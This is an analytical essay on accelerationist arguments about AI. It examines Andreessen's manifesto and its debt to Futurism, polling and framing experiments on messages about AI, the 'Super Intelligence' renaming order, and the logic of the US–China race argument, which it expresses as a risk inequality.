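Andreessen writes that societies, "like sharks, grow or die". He argues that without growth, people fight over a fixed stock of wealth and society decays. Beff similarly calls holding civilisation in a static equilibrium "a recipe for catastrophic failure". *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), an editorial in the journal Science, identifies this argument as a common accelerationist answer to existential risk.

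A person who has heard only about loss of control can choose delay as the safe option. If they also accept the claim that delay leads to collapse, they see no safe option, and going ahead at least offers a larger reward.

Stagnation would be dangerous if it lasted long enough. People need vaccines to stop pandemics and spacecraft to deflect asteroids, and politics could become more bitter if one group could gain only at another's expense. But pausing the most powerful AI models would be far from halting growth, since medicine, energy and existing AI systems could all keep improving. A society could also speed up again after wasting ten years on needless caution, whereas nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction.

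*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) discusses a milder version of the argument, called the innovation principle, under which governments address risks as they arise and don't hold back progress because of hypothetical concerns. This suits most products, because a company can recall a faulty car or patch a faulty program, but not loss of control of AI, which leaves no chance to fix the problem afterwards.

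### Caution as hostility to humanity

Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". The ideas include "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management", which he describes as names for a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. But a few lines later he criticizes a group of people, "our elites", to whom he attributes a nihilistic wish for fewer people and more suffering and death.

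In the a16z essay, Andreessen attacked people more directly. He borrowed economists' distinction between "Baptists", who sincerely believe in a rule, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it. The names come from supporters of alcohol prohibition. He counted paid AI safety researchers among the Bootleggers and said that "AI risk" had become a cult. A reader who accepts this can dismiss any warning as the product of money or fanaticism, without considering whether losing control of AI is likely.

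The suspicion has some basis, because companies do use safety rules against competitors. If mandatory audits cost $50 million, a large AI company could afford them but a start-up couldn't. Andreessen's example is the banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis. He says the biggest banks captured a law that Congress had sold as a way to break them up, and then grew larger. It makes sense to check who would benefit when the heads of AI companies ask for regulation.

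People with bad motives can still be right, and Andreessen concedes that impugning motives isn't enough. His firm also invests in AI companies, so his own motives are open to the same suspicion. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both e/acc and effective altruism as "a thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, complained that Andreessen cited 56 allies and nobody who disagreed, then declared dissenters immoral. Axios thought the manifesto's list of enemies spoiled an otherwise strong case.

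### The comparison with Futurism

In a passage on adventure, Andreessen paraphrases Marinetti's *The Futurist Manifesto* (1909), which he calls "a manifesto of a different time and place". It was the founding text of an Italian art movement that celebrated speed, machines and violence. In one English translation, Marinetti's line is "Poetry must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". Andreessen replaces "Poetry" with "Technology" and keeps the rest of the passage, including the claim that beauty exists only in struggle. He also lists Marinetti among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

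Both writers also write as a "we", admire trains and cars, praise courage and aggression, and scorn professors. Marinetti wanted to "sing the love of danger", and Andreessen believes "in risk, in leaps into the unknown". Such language makes risk-taking seem admirable, so it could make people more willing to go ahead with AI without persuading them that it is less dangerous.

Some critics also see a political connection. Third Bit (2026) points out that Marinetti's manifesto influenced Benito Mussolini, and calls Andreessen's citation of it "presumably not accidental". Marinetti did become a fascist, and he co-wrote the Fascist manifesto in 1919. Andreessen obviously chose the line on purpose. But his text and the one he cited conflict on the main political questions.

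| Subject | Marinetti | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|
| War | Glorifies it as the only cure for the world | Praises markets for diverting people who would otherwise raise armies, but wants the United States and its allies to be militarily strong |
| Women | Declares contempt for woman and opposes feminism | Calls technology open to everyone, whatever their gender or ethnicity |
| The past | Wants to demolish museums and libraries | Admires earlier inventors and industrialists |
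| The state | Celebrates militarism and patriotism | Favours free markets and liberal democracy, and names authoritarianism as an enemy |
| Usefulness | Attacks "utilitarian cowardice" | Defends technology by the lives it saves and the prices it lowers |

Andreessen insists that techno-optimism is not a political philosophy. Meyer (2023) rejects that claim in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen's politics in the manifesto are libertarian, but left-wing writers have issued accelerationist manifestos too. In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS*, Williams and Srnicek call for a modernity that neoliberalism cannot produce, and put climate breakdown first among the threats to civilisation.

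Not all of Andreessen's allies admire Marinetti. The writer Virginia Postrel, whom the manifesto also lists as a patron saint, shared it with her readers but had considered objecting to Marinetti's inclusion. She cited his call for war for its own sake and for the destruction of museums.

Critics who suspect accelerationists of authoritarianism would do better to examine what accelerationists propose rather than whom they quote. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* accuses accelerationists of putting a technological imperative above human dignity. Whatever its merits, that criticism doesn't depend on Andreessen having quoted Marinetti.

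### Reception

Accelerationists have mostly addressed other technologists. The New Atlantis describes e/acc as a reaction to tech leaders who worried about their own work, and Andreessen ended his June essay by calling AI engineers heroes. The wider public has been less receptive. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 and showed 2,818 of them statements expressing different positions on AI. Respondents rated their agreement from −3 to +3, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent the adult population.

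| Position | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI raises ethical problems such as bias and loss of privacy | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethical problems deserve attention over speculative harms | 1.0 |
| AI development should accelerate to gain the benefits | −0.3 |

Rethink Priorities estimated that over two-thirds of adults would rate the risk-related statements higher than acceleration. Acceleration's average rating of −0.3 is close to neutral, and it doesn't show whether most people disagreed slightly or a large minority agreed while others disagreed strongly. Adults aged 18 to 24 and Asian Americans were slightly in favour on average. Women were less favourable than men, people over 65 were especially negative, and Democrats and independents were about equally opposed.

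In the same survey, 56% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all, so alarm doesn't fully explain these answers. People can be fairly calm about a technology and still see no reason to speed up its development.

The survey also compared two wordings of the ethics statement. Half of those who saw the statements read the plain version, and the other half read the one that ranked ethics above speculative harms. Agreement was 0.4 points higher for the plain version. The survey didn't test why, but perhaps people dislike being asked to dismiss one concern to express another. If so, Andreessen's attacks on cautious people would lose him support among the general public.

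Other polls suggest that accelerationists have a small natural audience. When the Institute for Family Studies asked voters to choose among four descriptions of AI, 8% chose "exciting" and 21% "intriguing", while 71% chose "concerning" or "a big threat". In the AP-NORC poll, only 8% of Americans thought AI was developing too slowly. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), which surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024, found that concern about AI was associated with people's views on unrestricted innovation and precaution. This correlation can't show whether praising innovation would make anyone less concerned.

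No published experiment appears to test accelerationist wording itself. The Rethink Priorities statement recommended speed for the sake of the benefits, without calling delay murder or critics enemies. Engagious ran its dial tests on messages about AI risk. Other researchers have shown people articles about the benefits of AI, but an article about a new cancer treatment doesn't claim that caution causes deaths.

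A researcher could fill this gap by giving every group the same article about medical benefits. Some groups, chosen at random, would also read that people will die if AI is delayed, that nobody can stop AI, or that its critics oppose human progress. Respondents would then say how likely they think humans are to lose control of AI and, separately, whether they want development to go ahead.

Accelerationists have also struggled to turn their language into a political programme. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht argued in spring 2026 that maximal accelerationism was "more luxury belief than policy platform". Its supporters had mainly sought to block state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law. This delayed regulation but left friendly politicians with nothing to tell voters who were worried about AI.

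Leicht also described how Leading the Future, an accelerationist campaign group, attacked Alex Bores, a congressional candidate responsible for a moderate AI safety law in New York. In Leicht's view as a strategist, the attacks brought Bores publicity and donations, though Leicht granted that Bores might still lose and that people would dispute the effect of the group's spending.

Leicht wants a pro-technology movement to survive, and recommends that it support outside oversight of AI companies and help for workers in exchange for continued progress. Its politicians would also need an answer to a rival in a primary debate who calls for a pause because AI is putting lives and jobs at risk. Leicht admits not knowing what that answer should be, and urges accelerationists to draft possible answers and poll them before the 2028 election.

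## Heroic accounts of technology

Heroic accounts of technology usually have four parts: a great problem, a breakthrough that could solve it, a group of builders who dare to try, and a danger that the speaker treats as necessary for the achievement. Accelerationists borrow this story, as Andreessen did when he called AI engineers heroes. But the story doesn't depend on the claim that delaying AI causes deaths, and people with no view on the speed of AI development can tell it too.

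### How the story works

A larger risk seems reasonable when the problem it could solve is larger. A one in a hundred chance of disaster looks reckless for a better search engine and perhaps tolerable for a cure for cancer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. But he also criticised AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. A speaker can therefore promise enormous benefits without casting anyone as a hero, and interpreting the experiments on this subject requires distinguishing the two.

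Governments also give heroic accounts of AI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as uniting "America's brightest minds, most powerful computers, and vast scientific data". Energy Secretary Chris Wright placed it in the tradition of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use*.

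Praise for the people who build AI can replace an argument about its safety. After a lunch with technology executives on 29 September 2026, Trump referred to "the biggest, the smartest, the greatest people anywhere in the world at this", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. When a reporter asked why the public need not worry about AI and why the government should not require safeguards, Trump answered that the industry has people who love the country and the world, according to NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」！民調僅25%挺他 法律效力也成謎*. Earlier that month, he had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, in a post quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Trump opens poll proposing new name for artificial intelligence*.

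Engineers of good character are less likely to misuse AI deliberately, but they can still train a system that nobody manages to shut down.

In September Trump called AI safety concerns a "hoax", which denies that there is a risk to accept. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that on 4 December he defended the name "super intelligence" and added that the technology "might be too super", so people had to be a little careful. He was describing the danger as an excess of the quality he was praising. That remark could leave a listener both more aware of the risk and more impressed by the technology, whereas someone who believed the "hoax" remark would see less danger.

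Some achievements have required people to take risks. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall swallowed a culture of bacteria to show that they inflame the stomach, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery. People admire the experiment partly because Marshall risked his own health. A company that builds a dangerous AI system also endangers people who never agreed to the risk, and a story about the builders' courage draws attention away from those people.

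A defender of the builders could reply that societies routinely impose risks on bystanders, as when aircraft fly over the homes of people who never travel, and that almost everyone would benefit from a cure for cancer. This is fair, but governments also certify aircraft and license pilots. The comparison with aviation is therefore a better argument for developing AI under similar oversight than for relying on the builders' courage.

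### Awe, Prometheus and Frankenstein

In *American Technological Sublime* (1994), the historian David Nye described how Americans marvelled at railways, bridges, skyscrapers and electric light, much as they did at Niagara Falls. "Sublime" is a philosophical term for the awe, mixed with fear, that people feel before something vast or powerful. Nye argued that sharing this feeling helped unite a diverse country.

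Nye drew on Immanuel Kant's account of the sublime, which held that people can enjoy a storm or a volcano in this way only from a safe place. A visitor to a new bridge can feel its power and then go home, but someone who thinks AI might escape human control has no such safe place. The same grand description of AI might therefore inspire awe in people who feel protected and fear in people who don't, though the experiments below don't test this conjecture.

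In Greek myth, Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humans, and Zeus chains him to a rock where an eagle eats his liver every day. In this version, the hero suffers and everyone else gains. Mary Shelley subtitled her novel *Frankenstein* (1818) "The Modern Prometheus". Victor Frankenstein also seizes a forbidden power, by bringing a creature to life, but the creature kills his brother, his friend and his bride. Prometheus comes across as more heroic, largely because the harm from his act falls on him rather than on others.

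The contrast is less clear in the older sources. In Hesiod's version, Zeus also punishes humanity by sending Pandora, who releases evils into the world from a jar. In Shelley's novel, the creature turns violent after its maker abandons it and strangers drive it away, so a reader could conclude that inventors must look after what they make. Applied to AI, that reading supports testing and supervision, while the popular reading, that nobody should play God, supports a ban.

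Communication researchers use these stories to classify news coverage. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a "social progress" frame, in which technology solves problems and improves lives, with a "Pandora's box" or "Frankenstein's monster" frame, in which technology runs out of control and leads to disaster. In a national panel survey that Brewer analysed, respondents brought up both frames for AI themselves, and their likelihood of doing so varied with how much technology news they used. Many people who hear a heroic message about AI have therefore already heard the opposing story.

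### The name "Super Intelligence"

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September, told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, says that American scientists founded the field seventy years ago, credits the country's "entrepreneurial spirit" and promises "limitless opportunities". It does not mention risk, though six companies signed separate voluntary commitments on safety controls and audits the same day.

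Trump said he objected to the old name because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He had asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose a replacement. More than 50,000 people responded, and 65% preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*. The poll is weak evidence of wider public opinion, because the voters were followers who chose to take part, and both names were flattering.

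The order did not change the legal meaning of the term. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" covers whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, and that the order places no obligations on private parties. The legal definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, so the order's term also covers a program that recommends films.

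Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, meant such a system when he warned that it is hard to imagine humanity controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", as Giella reports. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. Federal agencies now use almost the same word for spam filters, but the bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence in roughly the researchers' sense.

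The confusion could affect opinion in either direction. A patient who hears that a hospital uses Super Intelligence may imagine something far more powerful than a program that reads X-rays. People who get used to harmless products with that name may pay less attention to researchers' warnings about superintelligence.

Commentators mostly expected the name to fail. eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) reported doubts among experts, including the marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé. He thought the White House was worried that a backlash could slow economic growth and let China take the lead, and he told Newsweek that the name was unlikely to catch on unless technology leaders adopted it. According to The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*, CNN's data analyst Harry Enten argued that the name could backfire, since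 88% of Americans in a September CNN/SSRS poll were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised comparison of the two names, but there is more evidence on how many people use the new one. Enten found that "artificial intelligence" remained the more common Google search in all 50 states. A Washington Post analysis, cited in IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, found that Republican politicians used the new terminology in only about one in 12 of their online posts about AI. This was despite Trump's 8 October post saying that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY". But people who don't use the new name can still react to it when they hear it.

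The closest thing to a test is a Census Bureau survey that now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence.

| Does the business use it? | Previous survey | 19 October–1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

The share of respondents answering "no" fell, and the share who didn't know rose by 4.3 percentage points. If respondents had taken "Super Intelligence" to mean something more advanced than ordinary AI, more of them should have answered "no", so the change looks more like confusion than a new impression of the technology. The change may also be unrelated to the name, because the bureau did not randomly assign the wording and its files do not record when the new wording began. The question was about what firms do, so the answers don't measure whether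 the name makes anyone more willing to accept the risks of AI.

### Experiments with good and bad news about AI

Researchers have tested positive messages about AI more thoroughly than they have tested its name. The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest because it dates from March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. They surveyed 1,936 American adults and gave everyone a short definition of AI. One group also read that, according to some, AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that, according to some, it could disrupt lives and end humanity. A third read both sentences, and a control group read neither.

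Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 in the control group. Only the gap between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that a single hopeful sentence raises support above the control group's level.

Pictures alone made no clear difference, but they seemed to strengthen the effect of a sentence that matched them. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri. It was lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the frightening sentence with menacing machines from films, such as the Terminator.

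Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen used much longer messages in an experiment published in Science Communication in 2025. They surveyed 3,165 American adults in May 2024. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group of 1,330 read nothing more. A second group of 829 read a 426-word mock news article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", about more accurate diagnosis, more efficient work, facial recognition for public safety and personalised teaching. The remaining 877 in the analysis read a 405-word article about the risks of AI in the same areas. The risks included students never learning to write and spending more time with devices than with teachers.

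The table gives the differences from the control group on seven-point scales.

| Opinion | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for further AI development | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
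| Trust in science to overcome problems | No significant change | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand all possible problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

The paper reports identical effects and p-values for whether the benefits outweigh the risks and whether people support further development. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. If it is an error, the figures for one of the questions are wrong. The paper describes the effects as going in the same direction for both questions.

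An increase of 0.24 is about the same as one reader in four moving up a point and the rest not changing. It is 4% of the scale's range, compared with 11% for the fall of 0.67. The risks article had the larger effect, but its examples may have been more vivid or less familiar, so this doesn't prove that bad news is inherently more powerful.

The benefits article increased readers' support for AI development but did not reduce their support for regulation. Readers were also about as likely as the control group to want scientists to understand the problems first.

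Palm and colleagues interpret their results as emphasis framing. But readers also changed their beliefs about what AI would do to jobs and health care, so at least part of the effect may be ordinary persuasion. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so its impatient members could stay in unless they failed an attention check. This could bias the comparison, because impatient people may view AI differently from patient readers.

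### Good news about AI and the environment

A more recent experiment seems to contradict the finding on regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, analysed answers from 2,142 Americans. The positive message was that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative message was that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity a year as Ireland. Some readers were told that the information came from a scientific source and others that it came from a news article. A control group read no message.

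All the answers below are on scales from −100 to 100, and the figures are differences from the control group.

| Opinion | Positive, scientist | Positive, news | Negative, scientist | Negative, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | −2.5 | −6.0 | +7.6 | +3.3 |
| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | +14.5 | +16.4 | −4.5 | −8.1 |

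Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but their evidence is weaker than this implies. With the two positive versions combined, support fell by 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 9.8 to a rise of 1.4. The researchers had predicted a fall and so used a one-sided test, which makes a fall easier to detect, but the combined result still missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.069), and only the news version met it.

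The 3.5-point gap between the two positive versions is well within what chance could produce, so it isn't evidence that the journalist was more persuasive than the scientist. Across all the outcomes, the source made a significant difference only once, when the scientific version did more to interest people in AI-enabled fridges. With so many comparisons, one such result is unsurprising. The source also had little chance to matter, because the versions differed by only a few words and a link, and the news article was itself about research.

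People who read about AI's electricity use also became 10.5 points more pessimistic about its effect on humanity in general, while the positive message had no significant effect on this view. The researchers suggest this may be because the negative text discussed AI broadly and the positive one concentrated on buildings. The positive message did make people more interested in AI-enabled thermostats and in paying for a chatbot, although it didn't make them expect to use chatbots more.

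### Why the results differ

The two recent experiments' results on regulation differ less than their summaries suggest. Neither experiment found a clear fall in support for regulation after positive messages taken together, though both results are compatible with a small fall. In each, the negative message raised support by roughly 3% of the scale's length.

If the difference is real, the questions could explain it. Brodeur and colleagues asked about environmental rules right after telling people that AI could help the environment, so the message bore directly on the need for those rules. Palm and colleagues asked about federal regulation of AI development in general. Better medical diagnosis gives people little reason to oppose such regulation, which would also have to address privacy, jobs and safety. The environmental message may also have weakened its own effect, because it attributed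 the largest energy savings to AI combined with government policy.

Length and timing probably explain why Bingaman and colleagues found such a small effect. Their participants read a sentence of about twenty words in 2020, when few people had used a chatbot. Palm and colleagues gave theirs a full page of concrete examples four years later. Support differed between readers of good and bad news by 4.5% of the scale in the earlier experiment and 15% in the later one. Because the length, content and date of the messages all changed together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

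None of these studies isolates the effect of a heroic tone. Each compares people who read good things about AI with people who read bad things or nothing, so any change could come from the promised benefits alone. A message about an 8% energy saving, for example, is positive but presents no one as a hero. To measure what the heroic tone adds, an experimenter would need to report the same saving both as a plain estimate and as the triumph of daring engineers who accepted the dangers of their work.

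The new government name allows a simpler test. A pollster could ask a random half of respondents whether they support the further development of artificial intelligence, and the other half whether they support the further development of Super Intelligence. Printing the same definition under both questions would bring this close to an equivalence frame. Some respondents would still react to Trump rather than to the word "super". To help estimate how many, the pollster could ask respondents afterwards whether they had heard the name before, and from whom.

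## How the race argument makes risk seem acceptable

A listener who hears that AI could cure cancer may still ask whether it is safe. A politician who talks about a race with China instead asks whether it would be worse if China won. Someone who is very afraid of losing control of AI can still answer yes.

When Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to build AI into more of their systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). In other words, he would rather field AI systems that don't quite pursue the goals people intend than wait for ones that do.

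The race argument could lead people to accept a great deal of danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. During the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to the communists was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang feared that officials might likewise tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

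The race argument has five premises:

- The United States and China are in a contest over AI.
- The contest has a finish line.
- The winner gains a lasting advantage.
- Caution would cost the United States its lead.
- China will not slow down.

### Why the rivalry is more than a slogan

In 2017 China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology, and that the computer scientist Gao Wen has called it the "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks. Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of a race, report Anthropic's finding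 that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities.

An authoritarian government with far better AI than anyone else could do enormous harm. It might break into other countries' networks, or find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that deter a nuclear attack. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but call that fear reasonable.

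Aschenbrenner also took loss of control seriously. He argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to pause and make its systems safe at the most dangerous moment. A country level with a careless rival would risk falling behind if it paused. On this view, racing now makes caution possible later, so even someone who cares only about preventing extinction might favour it.

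Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan depends on China not attacking before the United States wins, China accepting American terms afterwards, and the US government wanting to use its lead for safety. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home.

In September 2026 Trump had an opportunity to use some of the American lead for safety. Amodei's proposed slowdown included negotiations with China, as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported, but Trump refused it in order to keep the lead. A government that considers every month of its lead too valuable to give up will never use that time for safety.

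### The contest and its finish line

It is less clear that China is racing towards the same thing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* examined AI+, the country's main AI plan, and found no mention of AGI or superintelligence. The plan is mostly about spreading AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with demographic change. China's latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme.

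Published plans can't rule out a secret programme, and a government can change its plans. China could also gain markets and military strength at America's expense without trying to build superintelligence, but these are ordinary stakes in a rivalry between large countries. A speaker who cites them as proof of a race and then warns of permanent domination has given evidence for a smaller danger than the one in the warning.

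Politicians often compare AI development to the space race, which had an obvious end when astronauts reached the Moon. Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no such endpoint, because a country that falls behind can keep working. To win permanently, the leader would have to conquer its rival, wreck its research or threaten it into submission. They think politicians who want to do any of this should say so.

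The best candidate for a finish line is an AI system that can improve itself. If each improvement made the next one faster, a lead of a few weeks could grow until no competitor could catch up. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would happen, since technologies usually run into diminishing returns and AI also needs chips and electricity. Their reasons don't rule it out, and if it did happen, being first would matter a great deal.

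American officials under both Biden and Trump said they were trying to win the AI race, but they disagreed about what winning meant. Members of the Biden administration worried about China reaching AGI first, so they restricted its access to advanced chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips abroad.

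### How long a lead lasts

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up safety rules to win the race. Its supporters expect to win first and deal with the dangers afterwards, a plan that makes sense only if the lead lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of competing models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

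Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Abiri reports that the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. But such a gap shrinks as all models approach full marks, even if one is still much better at harder work.

Leads in some technologies have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, while AI methods spread through published papers, employees who change jobs, and rivals who train their own models on a leading model's answers. But AI also depends on advanced chips, so a country that controls their supply may keep an advantage that its software alone couldn't provide.

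A short lead could still be decisive. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence. The length of the lead therefore matters less than what a country could do with it before its rival catches up.

### What caution costs

Companies that want lighter rules say that compliance takes money and time away from research. Abiri replies that good regulation can speed up innovation. A British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress began reforming the process in 1992.

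These examples show that regulators can become faster, but not that regulation has no drawbacks. The drug figures also support the other side, because a review of 9.9 months is more than twice as long as the gap between o1 and DeepSeek's answer to it. Even an efficient regulator could use up a lead of that size. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do harm, and cites American banking reforms that raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

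How much a safety rule would reduce a lead in AI depends on the rule. A two-week safety test, during which the company continues its research, would barely affect the lead, whereas a long ban on training larger models could end it. Speakers who use the race argument often treat the two alike. In May 2026, Trump called off an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it, because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reported that the order laid out a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before release.

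### Whether China would slow down

The commentator Scott Jennings said in September 2026 that China "doesn't give a rip what we do here" and was speeding ahead with "zero regulation", quoted in Townhall's *Scott Jennings Calls the AI Panic Will Give China the Advantage* (2026). The claim about regulation is false. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass security assessments before offering chatbots and similar services to the public. Abiri reports that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months.

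But much of that regulation protects the Communist Party's control over what people read. It shows that Beijing will delay its own companies for political reasons, but not that it would delay them to prevent a loss of control over AI.

Chinese AI progress might slow even without an agreement. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) argues that slower American progress would also slow Chinese progress. If Chinese companies learn from American breakthroughs, fewer breakthroughs would give them less to copy. This effect would be strongest while China is behind, because a Chinese company that had caught up could continue alone, although finding a new method is harder than copying one.

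China could also speed up because the United States does. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which American technology controls and China's responses drive each other. Arbel and Tokson think race language could help create the race it describes, since each country treats the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the White House's plan for "global dominance" in AI made it hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, according to Transformer. One participant's complaint is weak evidence, but it fits this account.

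### The argument as an inequality

Suppose a country wants to minimise the harm it expects from two outcomes, a rival's victory and a loss of control. Racing makes the rival's victory less likely and a loss of control more likely. On these terms, racing looks better when:

Δq × D > Δp × L

Δq is the fall in the chance that the rival wins, and D is the harm if it does. Δp is the added chance of losing control, and L is the harm from that. Dividing both sides by Δp × D gives a limit on how much worse losing control can be before racing stops making sense:

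L / D < Δq / Δp

In an invented example, racing cuts the chance of a Chinese victory by 10 percentage points and adds 2 points to the chance of losing control. Racing is then favoured unless losing control would be more than five times (10 / 2) as bad as a Chinese victory.

Suppose that China speeds up in response, so that racing cuts China's chance of winning by only 3 points. The limit falls to 3 / 2 = 1.5. A person who thinks losing control would be three times as bad as a Chinese victory should favour racing in the first case and oppose it in the second, without changing their mind about either danger. If the faster pace also made both countries more careless and raised Δp to 3 points, the limit would be 1.

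Δp has to include the chance that anyone loses control, including China. If caution by the United States would only let a reckless China build superintelligence first, racing might add nothing to the danger or even reduce it. Racing would then be the better choice no matter how bad losing control would be. This is the strongest form of Aschenbrenner's argument, and it works only if the leader would in fact be more careful.

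How much worse extinction (L) is than Chinese domination (D) is a moral judgement as well as a forecast. Most people would survive domination, and later generations might end it, whereas nobody recovers from extinction. But someone who believes life under such a regime would be worse than death will set D at least as high as L. Racing is then the better choice whenever it reduces the chance of domination by more than it raises the chance of extinction (Δq > Δp).

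The inequality also omits war, which Rendall and colleagues count as a separate danger of racing. Governments in a hurry might let AI systems make nuclear decisions. One that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, and the race could worsen the dispute over Taiwan, where companies make much of the world's supply of advanced chips. A war term belongs on the right-hand side:

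Δq × D > Δp × L + Δw × W

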